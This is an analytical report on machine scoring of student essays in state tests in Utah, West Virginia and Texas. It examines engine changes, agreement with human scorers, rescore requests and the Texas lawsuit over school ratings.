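In 2014 Utah moved to new annual tests called SAGE. The American Institutes for Research (AIR), which also ran Ohio's tests, supplied them until 2018, according to the Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General's *A Limited Review of RISE Testing Issues* (2019). AIR had its own scoring engine, so PEG probably stopped scoring the state test when SAGE began. The current tests, RISE, followed in 2018–19.

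| Period | Test | Company | Essay scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2014 | Direct Writing Assessment | Measurement Incorporated | PEG, apparently alone |
| 2014–2018 | SAGE | AIR | An engine, with people scoring flagged essays from 2017–18 |
| 2018–19 | RISE | Questar | Unclear |
| 2019–2024 | RISE | AIR, later Cambium | Apparently an engine |
| 2024–25 | RISE, with new rubrics | Cambium | No automatic scoring |
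| From 2025–26 | RISE | Cambium | Automatic scoring due to resume |

The last two rows come from Jordan School District's *RISE Changes 2024-2025* (2024). Utah had revised its English standards, and the test needed new writing prompts and rubrics. People presumably scored that year's essays, which would also have given Cambium the human scores it needed to train new engines. In a memo to Salt Lake City's test coordinators, Lee explained that the practice test for grade 7 informative writing also needed more data and could not have automatic scoring until more students had taken part in the field test.

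The share of essays that people score in Utah is unclear. SIIA's *Empowering Educators with Innovative AI-Based Assessment Solutions* (2023), a profile of Cambium, reports that the company generally sends "unusual or borderline responses" to people. This practice resembles two of the Texas streams, but the profile gives no percentage, and Utah may have its own rules. Utah also doesn't appear to have published how often its engines agree with human scorers.

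### The 2017 change to the SAGE engine

Jordan School District's *Changes to the SAGE Writing Assessment Scoring Engine 2017-2018* gives the clearest Utah rule for human scoring. Starting that school year, the engine flagged an essay if at least 70% of it was copied from the reading passages or if at least 70% was the same text repeated. A person scored flagged essays from the end-of-year test. If the copying flag still applied after hand scoring, the essay got the lowest score.

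Ohio's 30% originality rule set almost the same limit as Utah's, but Utah had a person review the essay before the penalty applied. How much the review helped students depends on whether that person judged the student's own sentences or only confirmed the copying.

The update mainly stopped the engine from crediting copied and repeated text as the student's own work, and added no new quality for it to reward. The notice described this as a way to recognise "good" writing rather than to penalise students, and said the change had shown how much students struggled to use evidence from a text.

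Teachers were therefore to have students practise working evidence into an essay and then explaining it. The notice suggested a cycle for this:

1. Students write a SAGE practice essay, and the teacher uses the results to adjust the lessons.
2. They draft another essay in Utah Compose, a separate practice tool with its own engine.
3. The teacher compares the two sets of results and chooses a writing standard to work on.
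4. Students set goals using the tool's feedback, and later write a second SAGE practice essay.

Most of this is ordinary writing instruction. Comparing two engines is also a useful precaution, because a student who does well with only one may have learned something specific to that engine. But the prompts also differ, so one pair of scores can't show whether this has happened.

### Comparing years when the engine changes

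A new engine can move the average score even if students write exactly as they did before. Suppose the updated engine takes four points from the 3% of essays that copy too much. The average falls by 0.03 × 4 = 0.12 points. To separate this from a real change in writing, a state can run the previous year's essays through the new engine, as in this invented example:

| Essays written in | Engine | Average score |
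|---|---|---:|
| 2017 | Old | 5.00 |
| 2017 | New | 4.88 |
| 2018 | New | 4.95 |

The published average would fall from 5.00 to 4.95, even though writing scored by the same engine had improved by 0.07 points. The effect would also vary between schools. If 12% of essays at one school copied too much, its average would drop by 0.48 points. It is unclear whether Utah ran such a comparison in 2017. Texas, which retrains its engine during each test, could have a smaller version of the same problem every year.

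Utah's later changes made long comparisons harder still. When RISE replaced SAGE, the Utah State Board of Education (2021) promised to work on keeping trend data for all tested subjects. But it also limited the writing test to grades 5 and 8, and a 2019 presentation to the Utah Legislature that compared RISE with earlier years left writing out because it had no scale scores. (A scale score puts results from different versions of a test on a common scale.)

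The 2025 results again interrupted year-to-year comparison. Students now get a score from 1 to 6 for composition and one from 0.5 to 3 for conventions, and Lee told coordinators that nobody should add them together. She also warned against comparing English scale scores with the previous year's. After more than a decade of machine scoring, Utah still seems to have no continuous measure of whether its students' writing is improving.

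### Utah Compose and its first statewide year

Utah Compose is a website where students write essays during the year and get scores and suggestions within seconds. It uses PEG to score the essays and also offers planning charts, lessons and a record of earlier drafts. Teachers can add their own comments and adjust the scoring level, according to Utah Compose's support site.

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Large-Scale Automated Writing Evaluation Implementation*, studied the first statewide year of Utah's automated writing evaluation tool. They included all 337,473 Utah students in grades 4 to 11 in the 2015 school year, and compared the state English test results of frequent users with those of students who used the tool less or not at all.

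The two groups could have differed from the start, so Huang and Wilson used propensity score weighting. A statistical model estimates each student's chance of being a frequent user from known characteristics. Light users who look like frequent users then count for more in the comparison. In the standard version of this method, a light user with probability p of being a frequent user gets this weight:

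Weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

A light user with an 80% chance of frequent use counts as 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 students, and one with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a student. The weighted average of the light users' scores estimates what the frequent users would have scored without much practice on the tool.

Frequent users did better on the state test, and the difference varied between groups of students. Huang and Wilson regard this as strong evidence for a causal effect, and their design is better than a simple comparison of users and non-users. But weighting can only balance characteristics that the researchers measured. For example, a teacher who cares a lot about writing may assign more essays in Utah Compose and also teach writing better in other ways. The study also can't easily separate the effect of the machine's feedback from the effect of writing more often.

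Huang and Wilson describe the benefit as significant, but in a sample this large, a statistically significant benefit can be very small. With 50,000 students in each of two simple random groups, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations would be statistically significant.

Wilson also has ties to the company that makes the engine. Miller (2015) reported in *Researcher studies teachers' use of automated essay scoring software* that Measurement Incorporated supported his research with indirect funding to his university. His earlier analyses of Utah data were reports for the company and the state board (Measurement Incorporated, 2018). The result may still be right, but it would be more convincing if researchers without those ties found the same thing.

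### Learning to write or learning to suit an engine

Students soon look for ways to raise a machine score. In the Delaware classrooms that Miller described, some found that adding details raised their scores, which is what a teacher would want. Others found that pasting in text from elsewhere also raised them.

*In Defense of Utah Write* (2013), a blog post by a Utah English teacher, gives a more favourable example from an earlier practice program whose algorithms, by the teacher's account, also scored the state tests. One student resubmitted an essay seven times in 22 minutes, mostly swapping in longer words from a thesaurus, and was annoyed that his score barely changed. Classmates who rewrote their essays properly got significantly higher scores. The teacher, who had 241 students and could not have marked every draft by hand, thought that any essay worth an A would get one from the program.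 But the program was usually more generous than the teacher, so an A from it did not guarantee a good essay.

The research summary on Utah Compose's own support site reports that students improve mainly when they revise an essay with the tool's feedback, and less when they start a new one. One study of grades 3 to 5 found no improvement in first drafts over the year, although students became better at using the feedback. The tool helps more with spelling and grammar than with content, and the summary concludes that it "will not transform writing outcomes" without good teaching.

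Students have about an hour for the state test and get no machine feedback. A student who can turn a weak draft into a good one after five rounds of suggestions may still write a weak first draft.

If PEG scored the practice essays and AIR's engine scored the state test after the change of engine in 2014, frequent users couldn't have done better simply by learning PEG's quirks. They might still have learned habits that raise scores on many engines, such as writing longer essays. Huang and Wilson also measured outcomes with the state English test rather than an independent judgement of students' writing. A more direct test would give frequent and light users the same prompt, without feedback, and have the essays scored by people who don't know how often each student used the tool.

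### West Virginia's annual check

West Virginia also used an engine on its state writing test for several years and involved many teachers in checking it. The state had previously brought teachers to Charleston to score essays, paying for their time, lodging and meals. Sandy Foster, a state testing official, said in THE Journal's *The Surprising Truth About Writing Auto-Graders* (2013) that this was good training for the teachers but so expensive that the state could cover only three grades. The state then adapted an engine from the publisher CTB/McGraw-Hill, and the engine scored each essay from one to six.

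Every year, 50 to 60 trained teachers spent several days scoring essays that the engine had already scored, without seeing its scores. Foster told THE Journal that human and machine scores usually correlated more closely than two human scores did. A study by the West Virginia Department of Education (2018) found that, with few exceptions, the engine agreed with well-calibrated human scorers only about as often as they agreed with each other. It also found that the human scorers in grades 3 and 4 had room to improve.

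The department counted scores within one point of each other as well as exact matches. On a six-point scale this is a lenient measure. If 80% of essays deserve a 2, 3 or 4, a program that gives every essay a 3 is within a point 80% of the time.

Foster's comparison is more impressive, but an engine can agree with a reader more closely than a second reader does and still make mistakes that matter. Suppose two readers' scores correlate at 0.70, and call the average score that a great many readers would give an essay its true score. If readers' errors are independent, one reader's scores correlate with the true scores at √0.70 ≈ 0.84. An engine that correlates with the true scores at 0.90 would then correlate with one reader's scores at about 0.90 × 0.84 ≈ 0.75, more than the 0.70 between two readers. The engine would be more accurate than one reader on average, but its remaining errors could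 fall repeatedly on the same kind of essay.

Involving teachers may also have helped West Virginia win support for machine scoring. Education Week (2014) reported that many people were won over after a study found that a trained teacher and the engine together did better than two trained teachers. Writing scores also rose after the state introduced the technology, but that could reflect better writing, more lenient scoring or students learning which features raised their scores.

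### Why Utah had no comparable dispute

There is little evidence that Utah avoided a dispute because its scoring was better. Measurement Incorporated reports that PEG agreed with human scores more than any other entry in both rounds of a 2012 competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. That result is encouraging, but the competition didn't use Utah's essays, and a different company took over the state's tests two years later. Starting in 2017–18, Utah sent copied essays to a person, which may have prevented some complaints like those in Columbus.

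Lower stakes are a more likely reason. Utah tests writing in only two grades, neither in high school, according to the Utah State Board of Education's *Readiness Improvement Success Empowerment (RISE)* page. Students get a separate writing report, and OpenEd's guide *Utah RISE* reminds parents that they can opt out. In Texas, by contrast, essay scores can affect graduation. Utah schools did have something at stake, since the legislative auditor found that test results fed into school grades and decisions about struggling schools. It is unclear how much writing counted in those decisions.

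Utah's scoring scale may also attract less attention. Since 2025 the lowest composition score has been 1, so parents are less likely to see the kind of zero that caused alarm in Ohio.

Utah's serious testing dispute was about whether the tests worked at all. Questar's system failed repeatedly in spring 2019, and the state cancelled the company's ten-year, $44.8 million contract after one year. Of the 90 school leaders who answered the auditor's survey, 82 said the failures had or might have harmed their schools. The auditor examined outages, late data and missing scores but not essay scoring.

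Parents complained about machine scores, but mostly to teachers. The Utah Write teacher said the program caused most of the complaints they heard, often about classroom grades. Without published agreement figures, those parents would have had trouble arguing from one essay that the state's engine was unreliable. The Massachusetts fault was discovered because a teacher compared essays with their scores, and a similar fault in Utah could have gone unnoticed if nobody made that comparison.

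## What requested rescores reveal about the engine

Texas parents who think an essay deserved more points can ask for a human rescore, but only the school district can file the request. Districts also request rescores on their own initiative, and by 2026 they were submitting tens of thousands of tests a year. Many scores rise, which several superintendents take as a sign that the engine is unreliable.

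### How a district asks for a rescore

The district's testing coordinator files the rescore request in the state's online system and has to include a purchase order number, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. A person then scores the answer. The agency doesn't allow the score to fall, the Longview News-Journal reported. The district pays $50 per test if the score stays the same and nothing if it rises.

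Requests have a deadline. For the December 2025 tests, districts had from 15 to 29 January 2026, the Texas Education Agency told them.

A separate review in September 2026 is easy to confuse with these requests. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) describes how content experts gave about 27,200 students extra credit for typed answers of a word, a number or a phrase, where they might accept "ferst" for "first". The engine had not scored any of those answers, so the review does not show how accurate the engine is.

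### How many scores rose

*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that districts made 2,758 rescoring requests on the spring 2024 reading tests, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 scores rose in 2026, about 21% of the requests.

The last published count for 2025 is from late July, when nearly 6,200 scores had changed and the agency was still processing requests. Menchaca wrote that the number of corrections doubled in 2026, which would put the final 2025 count at roughly 6,650, or 31%.

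Several districts have given their own results. Arlington's results come from the district itself and from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* (2025). Schertz-Cibolo's come from KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026).

| Year | District | Submitted | Share that rose |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 | Dallas | Over 4,600 answers | About 43% |
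| 2025 | Dallas | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| 2025 | Arlington | 4,370 requests | 25% in grades 3–8, 16% in high school |
| 2025 | Alpine | 79 tests | About 37% |
| 2026 | Dallas | Over 5,100 tests | 34% |
| 2026 | Arlington | 3,268 responses | 22% |
| 2026 | Schertz-Cibolo | 597 tests | 24% |

The counts measure different things. Dallas's 4,600 answers in 2024 exceed the 2,758 requests for the whole state, probably because one test can contain three written answers. Northside, a San Antonio district, reported that 3 of its 60 tests reached a higher performance level in 2026, but other scores may have risen without changing the level.

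Rescoring changed a larger share of tests in the lower grades in both districts that reported grade levels separately. In Schertz-Cibolo, 133 of 452 tests in grades 3 to 8 changed (29%), compared with 11 of 145 high school English tests (8%).

The agency's officials prefer to give the changed scores as a percentage of all tests. The scores that rose in 2026 were about 0.4% of the 3.2 million reading tests, and officials had already described the 2025 changes as a very small part of the total. That percentage can't be used to estimate how many of the other scores would have changed, because nobody asked for a second reading of most tests.

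### Why the percentages are not error rates

Suppose two careful readers using the same rubric would give different totals to 45% of essays, and the second total is as likely to be higher as lower. The second reader would then give higher totals to 22.5% of essays and lower totals to another 22.5%, even though neither reader was at fault. Texas doesn't lower scores, so the district would see only the increases.

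The 45% is a reasonable assumption. In the spring 2024 random sample, two Texas readers gave different scores on any one trait in about a third of the essays, and every essay has two traits.

Districts also don't choose tests at random. They mostly send in the ones whose scores look too low. Here is an invented district where a teacher reads 1,000 essays and is fairly good at guessing what a second scorer would do:

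| A second scorer would give | Essays | Teacher submits | Number submitted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A higher score | 225 | 60% | 135 |
| The same score | 550 | 20% | 110 |
| A lower score | 225 | 5% | 11 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 256 |

Of the 256 submitted essays, 135 (53%) would get higher scores. That share is higher than any district figure in the first table, even though the first scorer in this example has no bias.

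Now suppose the first scorer is harsh, so that 300 essays deserve higher scores and only 150 deserve lower ones. If the teacher chooses essays in the same way, the share of rescored essays whose scores rise goes from 53% to about 61%. If a district chose essays a little less carefully, that would cancel the increase. The rise rate therefore depends at least as much on how a district chooses essays as on how well the engine scores them.

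Short responses may push the rate up further. The request form offers to rescore "a test", and a reading test has two short responses as well as the essay. If the human scorer rereads all three answers, any one of them can rise. In 2024, two people disagreed on about 6% of one-point answers and 24% of two-point ones. If half of those disagreements went up, the chance of at least one increase on a randomly chosen test would be:

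1 − (0.775 × 0.97 × 0.88) ≈ 34%

That is almost exactly Dallas's rate in 2025 and 2026. The match may be a coincidence, since Dallas didn't choose tests at random and the agency doesn't explain how much of each test it rescores. But the match shows that a rate of about a third could come from ordinary disagreement.

The statewide trend fits this explanation too. Requests tripled in 2026 while score increases only doubled, as you would expect if districts had already sent in their most promising cases and were now sending in less promising ones.

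Part of the growth came from the free automatic rescoring of essays within one point of the next performance level. One official told Menchaca, in a passage that KSAT republished, that the district had submitted tests from students who were two points away because the state was already rescoring those who were one point away. Choosing tests by their distance from a level is useful to a school, but it doesn't identify the tests with scoring mistakes. Somerset flagged answers and then learned that the state had already rescored most of them. It submitted only four more tests, and three scores rose.

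### The third-grade results

The 2025 third-grade results are much harder to explain by ordinary disagreement. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% of the scores rose, according to the Longview News-Journal. In nearly 40% of cases, the increase was at least 4 points on the 10-point essay scale. Statewide, scores rose in about 70% of third-grade requests. Without third grade, Dallas's overall rate of increases would have been about 30%.

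Careful selection could produce a rate of 85%, and Dallas may have been especially selective, since third grade made up only 8% of its requests. The size of the increases is harder to explain this way. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and human scorers differed by two or more points, in either direction, on only 7% to 13% of summed trait scores. A four-point gap on the whole essay should be much rarer. If the differences were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, only about 1% of essays would rise by four or more. A district with 10,000 third-graders would have about 100 such essays, but Dallas found at least 150.

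Large jumps are more common for essays that start at zero, however, because the rubric requires an essay with zero for Ideas to also get zero for Conventions. If two new readers each give such an essay one point for Ideas and one for Conventions, the total goes from 0 to 4, even though each reader has moved it up by just one step on each trait.

Many of the rescored third-grade essays may have originally scored zero. In spring 2024, fixed rules gave automatic zeros to almost 16% of third-grade essays, including 5.4% for copying. At that rate, a district with 10,000 third-graders would have about 540 zeros for copying. If rescorers judged the child's own sentences instead of applying the 80% copying rule again, many of those essays could gain several points. The fault would be in the rule, not in the engine's predictions, and rescoring the random sample could not reveal it because the sample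 leaves out automatic zeros.

The engine may also have scored some third-grade writing badly in 2025. It had given too few full marks for third-grade Conventions the year before, and serious scoring errors on one or two essays in a hundred would barely have changed the averages that the agency monitors.

Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, asked, "What happened in third grade?" The agency could answer by publishing the original scores of the third-grade essays whose scores rose, and whether a rule, the engine or a person had assigned them. If most of the essays that gained four points had originally received zeros for copying, the rule needs changing. The problem is more worrying if the engine had given them 3s and 4s, because it would affect essays that no rule had singled out.

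### Comparing engine scores with human ones

Requested rescores would be much more informative if Texas reported how often they raised scores originally given by people. An agency official wrote to Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent of Alpine, that districts had challenged both human and machine scores and that the differences reflected "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". That may well be true, but rescoring could still raise one kind of score more often than the other.

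Menchaca reported that people had originally scored 42% of the answers whose scores rose in the 2026 figures, and computers 58%. That is about 5,600 human scores and 7,700 machine scores. The article doesn't give the same breakdown for all the rescore requests, so we can't calculate how often each kind of score rose. If machine scores made up more than 58% of the requests, they were less likely to rise than human scores.

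Machine-scored answers probably made up most of the 2026 rescore requests. In spring 2024, the latest year with published figures, 72% of reading answers had no human score. If the 2026 requests had the same mix, rescoring raised about 31% of the human scores but only about 17% of the machine scores.

This would be surprising if the engine were the main source of the errors, but it isn't a fair test. Texas sends people the answers that are hardest to score, and two people often disagree on those. Districts may also have requested rescores selectively, for example by looking for essays they thought a machine had scored.

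The agency could make a fair comparison by using its random sample. Chance alone decides which essays are in the sample for a person to score, so they should otherwise resemble the rest. Among essays with requested rescores, the agency would compare how often scores rose for those in the sample and for those scored by the engine, leaving out of both groups any essay the engine had flagged as doubtful or unusual. If both rates were 20%, a second reading would be no more likely to raise an engine's score than a person's. If engine scores rose 30% of the time and human scores 15%, the superintendents would have a strong case.

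This needs no new scoring. About a tenth of the 64,489 requests should concern students in the random sample. Removing the flagged essays would probably still leave several thousand, enough to detect a gap of two or three percentage points. Ideally, the rescorers would not know who or what gave the first score, or that a district disputed it. The agency's published procedure doesn't cover this.

Rescores from spring 2023, when people scored every answer, might also help as a comparison. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that rescore requests used to be rare, so there may be too few from that period to be useful. The districts that sued the state over its 2024 ratings asked for rescore records from 2021 to 2024, but the court dismissed the case without requiring their release.

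### The court and the superintendents

In that lawsuit, school officials testified that many of the tests they had questioned came back with higher scores. The Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals gave this little weight. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that written answers don't have precise scores, so a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

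A one-point change on a single essay could easily reflect ordinary disagreement between scorers rather than an engine error, because a third reader might side with either score. That explanation is weaker for a large group of essays that rise by four points, because careful readers rarely differ that much in the middle of the scale. Texas also treats human scores as the standard for the engine, so a disagreement is evidence against the engine, although one human reading is an imperfect measure of what most readers would give.

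Elizalde replied that one year "may be an outlier", but two years made a pattern. Repetition rules out a one-off accident, but selection could still explain the pattern, because it would produce a similar rate every year as long as Dallas chose tests in the same way. She asked the state only for changes that would give districts and families more confidence in the engine, not to abandon it.

Rinehart's stronger objection was to the state's A–F rating system. She accepted that readers vary but pointed out that the system makes no allowance for this and treats scores as "definitive, absolute, fully representative numbers". The court's reasoning supports her on this point. If nobody can say which of two scores is right, the first is no more certain than the second, but it still counts towards ratings and graduation unless a district pays to challenge it.

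In The Austin Chronicle, David DeMatthews, the University of Texas professor, found the rescore results concerning but did not think they proved that automated scoring was lowering scores. His colleague Rachel White told Menchaca that the growth in requests pointed to a problem of trust, whether a machine or a person had given the score.

Rescores matter to students whether or not the original score was correct. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, scores rose on 22 of the 59 tests submitted for rescoring in 2025, and seven students went from failing their English test to passing it. Some no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team. The results had arrived weeks after the school year ended.

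Rescores can also change school ratings. The agency left Arlington's 2025 rescores out of the ratings it published that August. Arlington ISD (2025) announced that after the agency added them, six campuses gained a letter grade and 38 improved an overall or partial score. Dallas estimated that requested and automatic rescores together lifted the ratings of five campuses in 2026.

### Who can afford to ask

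Because of the fee, a district's cost per higher score depends on how well it chooses which tests to have rescored. If 35% of the scores rise, the district pays $50 for each of the 65 unchanged tests in every 100. That comes to $3,250 for 35 higher scores, or about $93 each. If only 20% rise, each higher score costs $200. Schertz-Cibolo's high school requests would have cost about $610 for each score that changed.

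The Star-Telegram cited a television report that Arlington had spent over $200,000 on rescoring requests in 2025. That is close to $50 for each of its 4,370 requests, so it was probably the total before any refunds or waivers. With 16% to 25% of scores rising, the final bill would have been between $164,000 and $184,000. Across Texas, the 51,000 or so unchanged tests in 2026 would have cost districts about $2.6 million, roughly a quarter of what the agency reported saving in the first year of machine scoring.

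In *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, written for a Texas teachers' association, Cave (2025) wrote that many districts were already running deficits when they had to decide whether to take this risk. Districts also need staff to read essays or work out which scores are worth challenging. Northside used its own statistical model to choose campuses and submitted tests from only one. North East, another San Antonio district, looked at its students' scores and submitted none because it didn't expect rescoring to raise scores or ratings.

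A district requests rescores based on its own interests, which don't always match the student's. An essay scored three points too low may never be rescored if the correction wouldn't change the student's performance level or the school's rating.

Parents can ask the district to file a request, but $50 is a lot for some families to risk. Most students at Thomas Jefferson come from low-income homes. Its principal, Ben Jones, doubted that their parents would take that risk and was glad that the district took it for them. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature would have given parents a free human rescore if their child failed a test with machine-scored answers. The automatic rescoring that Texas adopted instead is also free, but it excludes students who failed by two points or more.

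More than 250 of the state's about 1,200 districts and charter networks requested rescores in 2026. Nearly nine in ten of those that made requests had at least one score go up.

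## The Texas dispute over zeros and falling scores

Texas first used its scoring engine in December 2023, on the tests that high school students normally have to pass to graduate. Roughly eight in ten written responses on the English II test got zero, according to Texas AFT, a teachers' union. On the spring 2023 test, which people scored, about a quarter got zero. Within a year, 33 school districts were in court arguing that the state could not rely on machine-scored tests to rate schools.

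### The first zeros

The union complained that the Texas Education Agency (TEA) had introduced the engine quietly, and said such a large change needed more explanation and perhaps a cautious pilot. TEA had announced the change in September, three months before the test. ESC Region 13 covered it in October training for district testing coordinators, but held its next events about it in January and February 2024. A district could therefore have known about the engine while many of its teachers learned of it only when they saw the zeros.

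In March 2024 the Texas Education Agency offered to tell each district's coordinator how many of the district's zeros on the December essays were for blank essays, how many came from condition codes, and how many went to essays with ordinary text. Coordinators could also book an appointment to read the essays in the last group. But at the appointment they could not ask about the scoring, have the rubric explained or request a rescore, because the agency might reuse the questions.

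ESC Region 13 later wrote that the zeros were correct and that students had gone off topic or had not answered the question. Statewide totals for the three kinds of zero would have helped the public judge that claim, but the agency's letter does not include them.

### Why December looked so different from spring

People have blamed the zeros on a harsh scoring engine, on the students who took the December test, and on the redesigned test with its new rubric.

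The redesign is the least likely cause of the rise in zeros from a quarter to eight in ten. It took effect in spring 2023, so students in both sessions had the same kind of essay and rubric, and the new format alone can't explain the difference. The December question may have been harder.

TEA pointed to the students. Many of those who test in December are retaking a test they have failed, and they would probably get more zeros from any scorer. But this explanation needs a very unusual group. Suppose first-time test-takers still got zero 25% of the time. Even if every retester got zero, retesters would have to make up 73% of the group:

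(0.73 × 100%) + (0.27 × 25%) ≈ 80%

If retesters made up 90% of the group, about 86% of them would have to get zero.

The share of English II responses that got zero is high but possible. The Texas Education Agency's *2026 STAAR Results* (2026) reports a similar share of students, 24%, in the lowest performance level across all the spring 2023 reading tests, so many of the students who failed may also have had zeros. Texas also gives the high school tests in June, so students who still need to pass in December are probably among the weakest writers.

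A harsh engine would have trouble producing the jump by itself. People scored about a quarter of the December answers, and their scores counted. If the students had been as strong as in spring, and people had given zero to 25% of the essays they read, the engine would have had to give zero to about 98% of the rest:

(0.25 × 25%) + (0.75 × 98%) ≈ 80%

The essays sent to human scorers included unusual ones, which are more likely to deserve zero. But even if the human scorers gave zero to half of their essays, the engine would have needed to give zero to 90% of the others. Officials monitoring the scores every day would probably have noticed a fault that large, though a smaller one could still have added to the zeros.

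### The same essays, scored by people and the engine

The random sample from spring 2024 offers better evidence about whether the engine scored more harshly than people, because both scored the same essays. This table uses the Texas Education Agency's published results for that sample. Grades 9 and 10 refer to English I and English II.

| Grade | Human average (out of 10) | Engine average (out of 10) | Human zeros for Ideas | Engine zeros for Ideas |
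|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3.47 | 3.38 | 27% | 26% |
| 4 | 4.30 | 4.51 | 24% | 18% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.08 | 47% | 38% |
| 6 | 4.21 | 4.11 | 33% | 27% |
| 7 | 4.50 | 4.69 | 21% | 20% |
| 8 | 4.84 | 4.76 | 22% | 19% |
| 9 | 4.39 | 4.36 | 32% | 28% |
| 10 | 5.02 | 5.22 | 23% | 21% |

The averages are close, and in every grade the engine gave fewer zeros for Ideas than people did. A zero for Ideas makes the whole essay a zero, so the human column also shows how many essays people gave a zero overall.

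The sample leaves out essays with condition codes. With the automatic zeros included, roughly 29% of all English II essays got zero in spring 2024. Human scorers had given zero to about a quarter of responses the year before, so the increase in the first spring of machine scoring was much smaller than the December jump.

This is good evidence about spring 2024, but it can't settle what happened in December, because the December essay had its own version of the engine. An engine can also score students fairly in general but give the weakest writers scores that are too low, and those writers probably made up most of the December group.

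The most direct evidence would be the human and engine scores for a random sample of the December essays. TEA covers that session in a separate technical report. The agency could also look up the retesters' earlier essays, since people scored the spring 2023 test. If most of those students had already received a zero from a human scorer, the agency's explanation would be convincing.

### The zeros of spring 2024

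The argument soon spread to the younger grades. At an Austin school board meeting in September 2024, district administrator Dillon Finan said that 36% of students across Texas, and 48% of fifth-graders, had scored zero on the essay. "A machine gave them a zero on their test, not a person," he said, according to The Austin Chronicle.

The figures are believable, but Finan was probably wrong to blame the machine for most of the zeros. People gave zero to 47% of the fifth-grade essays in the random sample, nine percentage points more than the engine did. If people had scored every essay in grades 3 to 8 except those that got automatic zeros, about 36% would still have received zero. Finan's criticism fits the roughly 220,000 automatic zeros in these grades better.

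Finan also said that one in six students scored zero. He seems to have divided 846,231 zeros by about 5 million students, far more than took the test. Those zeros are 36% of about 2.35 million, which is close to the number of children in grades 3 to 8 who wrote a STAAR essay.

The redesign is a better explanation here than it was for December. Human scorers applying the new rubric gave a great many zeros. Finan said that if he, as a teacher, had given a test with results like these, people would have questioned whether it was valid. His concern about the question and the rubric is reasonable, but going back to human scoring would not remove it.

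### Did scores fall when the engine arrived?

Nick Maddox, a lawyer for the districts that sued, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that scores had fallen "fairly significantly" for all districts. The statewide results only partly support him:

| Subject | Answers the engine scores | Met grade level, 2023 → 2024 | Lowest level, 2023 → 2024 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reading and English | An essay and two short responses | 52% → 53% | 24% → 26% |
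| Mathematics | None | 43% → 41% | 27% → 31% |
| Science | One or two short responses | 46% → 42% | 25% → 28% |
| Social studies | One or two short responses | 50% → 49% | 23% → 24% |

Reading was the only subject in which more students met grade level, although the engine scores far more of that test than of any other. More students fell into the lowest level in reading, but the increase was twice as large in mathematics, which has no written answers for the engine to score.

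The share of students above the lowest level in reading fell from 77% to 72% in grade 7 and by two or three points in grades 3, 5 and 8. It rose by three points in grade 4 and did not change in grade 6. An engine could have contributed to the drop in a single grade without lowering results statewide. In grade 7, however, the engine gave the sampled essays a higher average score than human scorers did, so harsh essay scoring is unlikely to have caused the largest drop.

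### The lawsuit over the 2024 ratings

Five districts sued Mike Morath, the state's education commissioner, on 12 August 2024, three days before he was due to publish the A–F ratings of schools. A judge in Travis County temporarily blocked the ratings the same day. Another 28 districts joined just before a two-day hearing in September, and on 18 September the judge issued an injunction that kept the ratings blocked.

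Only one of the districts' four claims concerned the scoring engine. They also argued that Morath had adopted the year's rating standards too late, that he had made an A impossible for many high schools by raising the college and career readiness cut-offs late in the year, and that no independent body had validated the tests. More than 120 districts had already sued over the 2023 ratings, mainly because of the stricter readiness standards.

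Texas law generally protects state officials from lawsuits, so the districts had to show that Morath was acting beyond his legal authority. The Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled on 3 July 2025 that they had not shown this. It lifted the injunction and dismissed all four claims.

Evidence was the main problem in the dispute over the scoring engine. The state called several members of its technical advisory committee, a panel of testing experts, whose testimony ran to 160 pages. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who specialises in educational measurement, testified that automated scoring did better than a second human reader would. James Pellegrino, a former professor of psychology and education, said he knew of no evidence that it was unreliable.

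The districts called no testing expert, only school administrators who described results they found dramatic or could not explain. The court held that judging the reliability of a standardised test requires expert knowledge, so the administrators' doubts did not legally count as evidence against the engine.

The random sample from spring 2024 supports Ho on every short-response question except the two-point one in English II. The committee members were also defending a system they had advised the state on. The court considered the committee independent because nobody had shown that the commissioner or TEA controlled its conclusions.

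The districts also cited an early study that called the engine "not successful". The court found that they had taken the phrase out of context. It came from a field test, and the experts testified that they never rely on field-test data alone. After retraining, the engine met its criteria on every question.

### Unexplained results

One administrator testified that she could not explain an eight-point fall in fifth-grade science. The state's results show the same fall, from 34% of students meeting grade level in 2023 to 26% in 2024. TEA's director of assessment pointed out that the 2024 fifth graders had been in first grade when schools closed in spring 2020.

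The pandemic is a possible cause, but lost schooling would have had to do much more damage in science than in reading or mathematics, where fifth-graders' results fell by only two points and one point. The scoring engine isn't an obvious cause either, because the science test has only one or two short written answers. If about 4% of students were at each raw score near the grade-level mark, an eight-point fall in science would require nearly every student just above the mark to lose two raw points. The court concluded that there were too many possible causes to pick one, which seems right.

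The court attributed stranger results in single schools or on single questions to chance. Texas students had answered more than 100 million questions, so some very unlikely patterns were bound to appear. The court compared this to tossing a coin, where someone who tries a thousand times to get ten heads in a row will probably succeed at least once.

Chance has little effect on averages over large groups. It can easily explain an odd result at one small campus, but not an eight-point fall across hundreds of thousands of fifth-graders or a statewide rise in the share of English II zeros from a quarter to eight in ten.

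### The partial dissent

Justice April Farris of the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals agreed with the other two judges that the injunction had to be lifted because the districts had not shown that they were likely to win. But in a separate opinion, she objected to permanently dismissing the claim about the engine. The districts had repeatedly asked for discovery, in which each side can obtain documents and data from the other, and had received none. The trial judge ruled less than a month after the state asked to dismiss the case.

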